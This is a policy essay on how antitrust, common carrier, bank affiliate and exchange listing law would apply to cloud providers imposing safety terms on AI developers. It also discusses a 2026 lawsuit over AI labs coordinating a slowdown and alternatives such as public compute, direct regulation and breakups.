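A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that has to serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. US law does not treat cloud providers as common carriers, but a neutrality rule could bring them closer to that status. Ramzanali's draft bill bans only discrimination between similar users, so a provider could apparently refuse a developer if it also refused every similar developer.

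Even a full duty to serve has always had exceptions. Under the old common law, a carrier could turn away people who would not pay, goods it did not normally carry, and passengers who would not follow its reasonable rules. In *Jencks v. Coleman* (1835), a steamboat operator refused a passenger who came aboard to find customers for a coach line that competed with the operator's partner. Justice Joseph Story told the jury that the operator could do this if the partnership was reasonable and did not create an oppressive monopoly. Congress was stricter in 1887, when it banned railways from giving any customer an "undue or unreasonable preference".

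The Communications Act of 1934 similarly bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by telephone companies. Courts ask whether two customers receive a similar service, whether the company treats them differently, and whether it has a reasonable ground for doing so. Under that test, a cloud provider could require an evaluation only from developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, because larger models plausibly carry more risk. Google Cloud could not exempt Gemini just because Alphabet owns both.

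Courts have limited the precautions that railways can take with dangerous cargo. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that railways could not refuse radioactive cargo as too dangerous if it met federal safety rules. Two years later, another appeals court upheld a decision against railways that insisted on costly special trains for spent nuclear fuel. The railways had not shown that the extra safety was worth the expense.

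If Congress made clouds common carriers and also passed a weak safety law, a developer that met the law's standard could argue that a cloud couldn't require more. If there were no federal standard, the cloud would have to persuade a court that its own term was reasonable. Legislators could prevent both disputes by stating in the law that a cloud may refuse a developer with a missing evaluation or an unverified owner.

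Ramzanali's bill would also let anyone harmed by a violation sue for three times their losses, so a cloud that wrongly refused a developer could owe $3 billion for a $1 billion loss. The bill has no comparable penalty for supplying a dangerous developer, so a cloud that was unsure about refusing a developer would have good reason to keep supplying the chips.

The bill would also ban fees for moving data out of a cloud and require providers to help customers transfer it. These measures would make it easier for customers to leave a cloud over its high prices, but also over its strict safety terms.

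### A cloud acting alone

Unless a neutrality rule applies, an American company can generally choose its customers and announce its conditions in advance. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919. A cloud provider must still honour its existing contracts and obey civil rights laws, and a monopolist has less freedom to refuse to serve a competitor.

Courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half the market. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts AWS at about 28 percent of the world cloud market, Azure at 21 percent and Google Cloud at 14 percent. A developer might argue that the relevant market is much narrower, such as the market for clusters large enough for frontier training, where one provider's share could be higher.

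CoreWeave and other clouds without a lab face even less risk because they have no AI model to protect from competition. A chip maker such as Nvidia could also impose the same safety term on each cloud separately. Those terms would be harder to defend if the clouds were using Nvidia to agree among themselves.

### What makes a joint standard lawful?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include group boycotts, in which companies agree not to deal with someone. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, but judge most others under the "rule of reason". Under this rule, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harmed competition. The companies can respond that it also helped competition, for example by improving a product. The plaintiff can then show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved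 the same benefit.

Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, courts have treated boycotts as automatically illegal mostly when the companies involved used market power, or control of something competitors need, to shut a competitor out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could fit that description if they jointly refused to serve an outside lab, because they supply scarce compute and also develop models.

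The closest precedent concerns an industry association that tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Its members included gas utilities and manufacturers of competing burners. One manufacturer, Radiant Burners, complained that the tests were not objective and that the utilities would not supply gas for its unapproved burner. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. An AI lab could make much the same complaint if cloud providers with labs of their own wrote a test and then denied chips to anyone who failed it.

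Safety is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. An agreement among cloud providers to slow down AI releases would be vulnerable for the same reason. A shared test for whether a model can help build a weapon is easier to defend, since labs could still compete on price, quality and how quickly they pass.

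How cloud providers write the standard also matters. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel companies, was not immune from antitrust liability, but accepted that standards can help competition if experts judge products on their merits and the process keeps out biased interests.

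Taken together, these cases suggest that a common safety standard for clouds would be safest with the following features:

- The tests measure a stated risk, and developers know the passing score in advance.
- No cloud or lab controls the committee that writes the tests.
- The clouds do not discuss prices, the amount of compute they will sell, or release dates.
- Each cloud decides for itself whether to adopt the standard.
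- A developer that fails gets reasons and an appeal to someone outside the cloud.

A 2004 law gives some protection to bodies that write standards through an open and balanced process. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance owes only actual damages, not triple damages, if it loses. The law does not give the same protection to the companies that take part.

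Letting each cloud decide for itself reduces the legal risk of a shared standard but makes the standard harder to maintain. Under the invented figures used earlier for a neutral cloud, a provider could gain by dropping a term that its competitors kept. An agreement to punish any cloud that dropped the standard might prevent this, but it would look much more like a boycott.

### The September 2026 suit

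A current case could show how much AI companies can say in public about acting together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit that four chatbot subscribers filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. The subscribers say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

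Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit also relies on a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work, but they object to a "shortcut" that replaces individual responsibility with collective restraint. Fortune adds that they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

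The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since several executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything. If the court lets the case proceed on the public statements, cloud providers would need to be careful about endorsing one another's safety terms. For example, if the chief executive of Oracle proposed a common evaluation clause and his competitors welcomed it the same afternoon, a developer could bring a similar claim.

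In a case against clouds, a developer that lost its chips could point to a large, specific loss, whereas subscribers have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been. But the clouds could answer that they had only set conditions for using their machines and had not agreed to limit their own output. Google and SpaceX would have more trouble arguing this because both rent out compute and are also accused of agreeing to slow their labs.

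### Would an exemption help?

In November 2026 a business group asked antitrust experts whether AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety need special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven of the answers without naming the experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in government guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

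The experts disagreed about how much existing law allows. Several thought the rule of reason could separate genuine safety work from harmful agreements. One objected that courts would then have to weigh lost competition against safety, which the engineers' case may forbid and which competition agencies lack the expertise to do. Only one was open to an exemption. The experts were asked about labs slowing their releases, so none considered clouds that set terms for customers.

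Several experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Cloud providers could submit a draft standard and get an answer before using it. A favourable letter would not stop a developer or a state from suing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also thinks AI companies have more room to work together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

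The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration has been hostile to the idea. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

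### Should private companies decide who can build AI?

Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, told reporters that AI could escape human control if "private self-serving agreements" governed its safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

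The objection applies even more strongly to clouds than to labs, because clouds would be restraining other developers rather than slowing their own work. A few unelected companies would decide whether a university, a start-up or a foreign lab could train a large model. They could decide wrongly or use the power to protect a business partner, and the developer might have no way to appeal.

Defenders of cloud enforcement can reply that clouds already make such decisions. In late 2026 chips were scarce, so every large contract made some other developer wait. CoreWeave also privately decided that OpenAI would not lose its service for breaking the use policy. These decisions weaken the idea that clouds without safety terms are neutral, but they do not justify giving clouds more power.

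It would be better for a legislature to set the terms. A statute could name the dangerous abilities to test for, the size of model it covers, who approves evaluators, and where a rejected developer can appeal. Cloud providers would then check that a developer has a valid certificate, much as an airline checks passports without deciding who can enter a country. Providers obeying the same law would not need an agreement with one another, so the statute would remove most of the antitrust risk.

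Airlines face fines for carrying passengers without the right documents, which gives them a reason to turn away someone whose papers are valid but unusual. Similarly, a cloud provider that faced a penalty only for supplying an unsafe developer might turn away safe but unusual developers, while one that faced triple damages for a refusal might be too lenient. The statute would need to give providers a quick way to get an official answer in doubtful cases.

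Congress could not let the industry write binding rules on its own. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for the rest. A private body can draft rules if a public agency has the final say, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does over stock exchanges' rules.

The statute may be hard to pass. Fortune reports that President Donald Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

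### How banks must deal with their affiliates

Section 23B, added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1987, addresses a problem much like the one between an integrated cloud and its lab. A bank may lend to other companies in its group, but easy terms on those loans could hurt its depositors. Section 23B requires the terms to be substantially the same as those for comparable deals with outsiders, or at least as favourable to the bank. If no comparable deal exists, the bank must use the terms it would in good faith offer an outsider.

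The rule covers credit standards as well as price, and it applies when a bank provides services to an affiliate. A version for cloud providers could therefore cover safety terms if legislators named them. It would let Google Cloud be stricter with Gemini than with Claude, but not more lenient.

As with Apple's tracking rule, a company could comply with an equal-treatment duty by dropping the safety term for everyone. The parent company in the earlier monopoly-cloud example would do this, because it earned more when neither lab was subject to the term than when both were. The duty would therefore have to come with a minimum standard.

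Government examiners inspect banks' records for violations, including records of internal deals that outsiders never see. The United States has no equivalent inspectors for cloud providers, so it would have to create an agency or assign an existing one. Google would also need to record DeepMind's use of its machines as a transaction with written terms. This would cost far less than selling Google Cloud, but an examiner would still struggle to decide which outside lab was comparable to DeepMind.

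Regulators can also relax such rules under pressure. Section 23A, a companion rule, limits a bank's dealings with any one affiliate to 10 percent of its capital. In August 2007, during a credit crunch, the Federal Reserve let Citigroup and Bank of America each exceed that limit and lend up to $25 billion to their brokerage affiliates. A government that saw one lab as vital in a race with China might grant it a similar exception.

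### When a stock exchange lists its own shares

A stock exchange sets rules for the companies whose shares trade on it and can remove a company that breaks them. In 2006 the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange listed its shares there, so the exchange had to enforce those rules on its owner.

The exchange adopted special rules, which the SEC approved. Before the exchange lists an affiliate's shares, its regulatory staff must find that the affiliate meets the normal standards, and a separate oversight body must approve the finding. The staff then report on the affiliate every quarter, and an outside accounting firm reviews the affiliate's compliance once a year. If the affiliate breaks a listing standard, the exchange must notify it and report to the SEC within five business days.

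Australia went further when its main exchange, ASX, listed its own shares in 1998. The public regulator, not the exchange, decides whether ASX follows the listing rules. Britain's railways used a similar arrangement when a track owner ran its own trains.

Listing standards cover matters such as accounts and independent directors, so this kind of supervision goes beyond prices and would suit safety terms well. The extra work would be limited, because an auditor or public body would judge only the labs of the few companies that also run a large cloud. A supervisor that looked only at the cloud's own lab could miss a cloud treating rivals too harshly, so outside developers would also need a right of appeal. Companies delisted by an American exchange can already ask the SEC to review the decision.

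### The EU's Digital Markets Act

On 8 December 2026, the European Union brought AWS and Azure under its main law on large digital platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* names them as gatekeepers, meaning services that many businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission found that they were the two largest clouds in the EU and that their technical features made it hard to switch to another provider. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

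The Digital Markets Act mainly protects competition. Kirkwood reports that AWS and Azure will have to let users switch between software services offered through their clouds and move their data out continuously and in real time. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated markets, says in *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* that the Act also bans gatekeepers from using commercial data generated by their business customers.

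That ban could help with safety checks, because a developer might share a confidential evaluation with Azure more readily if Microsoft could not lawfully use it to improve its own models. The developer would still have to trust Microsoft to obey it, since the Commission could not easily tell where a Microsoft researcher got an idea.

None of these duties requires a cloud provider to hold its own lab to the same safety terms as other developers. The Act requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access for business users, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. Its ban on self-preferencing concerns how a gatekeeper ranks its own products, so it would not obviously cover a provider that waives an evaluation for its own lab.

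The Commission could add duties designed for clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the current duties were written with clouds in mind, and a separate investigation into whether the Act suits the sector is still open. For now, the Commission would rely mostly on companies' compliance reports and competitors' complaints to detect favouritism. Google Cloud is not covered, although Open Markets Institute Europe wants the Commission to investigate it. Taxpayers and the two companies bear the costs of supervision and compliance, but neither company has to sell anything.

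### Publicly owned compute

A government could also build its own cloud and set safety terms for using it. The government would have no commercial lab to favour and would not lose profit by refusing a developer. Ramzanali lists a public cloud among the ideas worth considering alongside his own bill.

Existing public supercomputers are too small to give governments much influence over frontier labs. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If it spent a whole year on one training run, at the speed assumed earlier, it would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than a 10^26 FLOP run needs.

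A public data center able to complete a frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $2 billion, at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang quoted. Its 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. A site that size might attract universities and small companies, but OpenAI was already using almost 50 times as much power at the end of 2025.

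A government that ran a public cloud could still treat developers unequally by favouring a national champion or its own military projects. Public auditors, legislators and courts could check for this, though secret defence work would be hard to examine. The cloud's terms would also bind only the developers that chose to use it, and a lab that disliked the terms could keep renting from Amazon.

### Regulating developers directly

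A regulator could place the safety duties directly on developers, wherever they train their models, as the EU's AI Act does. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this approach to an antitrust exemption, arguing that the leading developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

Under direct regulation, a lab would have to meet the legal minimum even if the cloud provider that owned it was lenient. The regulator might also be lenient, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the labs later, so courts, legislators and outside researchers would have to watch for that. The regulator would also need people who could judge evaluations of frontier models, and labs can pay such people far more than governments usually do.

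Cloud providers could still help the regulator by checking customers, sharing billing records and cutting off a developer if needed. For a lab with its own data centres, the regulator would need inspectors and the power to impose fines or stop a model from going on sale.

### Comparing the options with a breakup

A breakup would do more than any of these measures to remove a cloud provider's reason to favour a lab, and outsiders could easily check it. Ramzanali argues it need not hurt shareholders, since the separate companies might be worth more, and an independent cloud provider could attract customers that do not want to buy from a competitor. But it would take time. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the resulting breakup took effect in 1984. A statute could be faster, though the companies would probably challenge it in court.

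The table assumes that legislators extend section 23B's approach and exchange-style supervision to safety terms, and that a breakup follows the Vanderbilt blueprint.

| Option | Equal treatment within a cloud | Equal terms across clouds | Reach over self-build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty modelled on section 23B | Yes, if examiners can see internal dealings | No | Only if the law counts a lab's use of its parent's machines as a transaction |
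| Supervision modelled on exchange self-listing | Yes, with a right of appeal for outsiders | No | Only if the supervisor can also inspect the parent's private data centres |
| Digital Markets Act as it stands | No, because its duties for clouds are commercial | No | No |
| Publicly owned compute | Yes on the public cloud, unless the government has favourites | No | No |
| Regulator that binds developers | Yes for the legal minimum, but clouds can add unequal terms of their own | Yes for the legal minimum | Yes |
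| Full separation | More likely, but not guaranteed without a neutrality rule | No | No |
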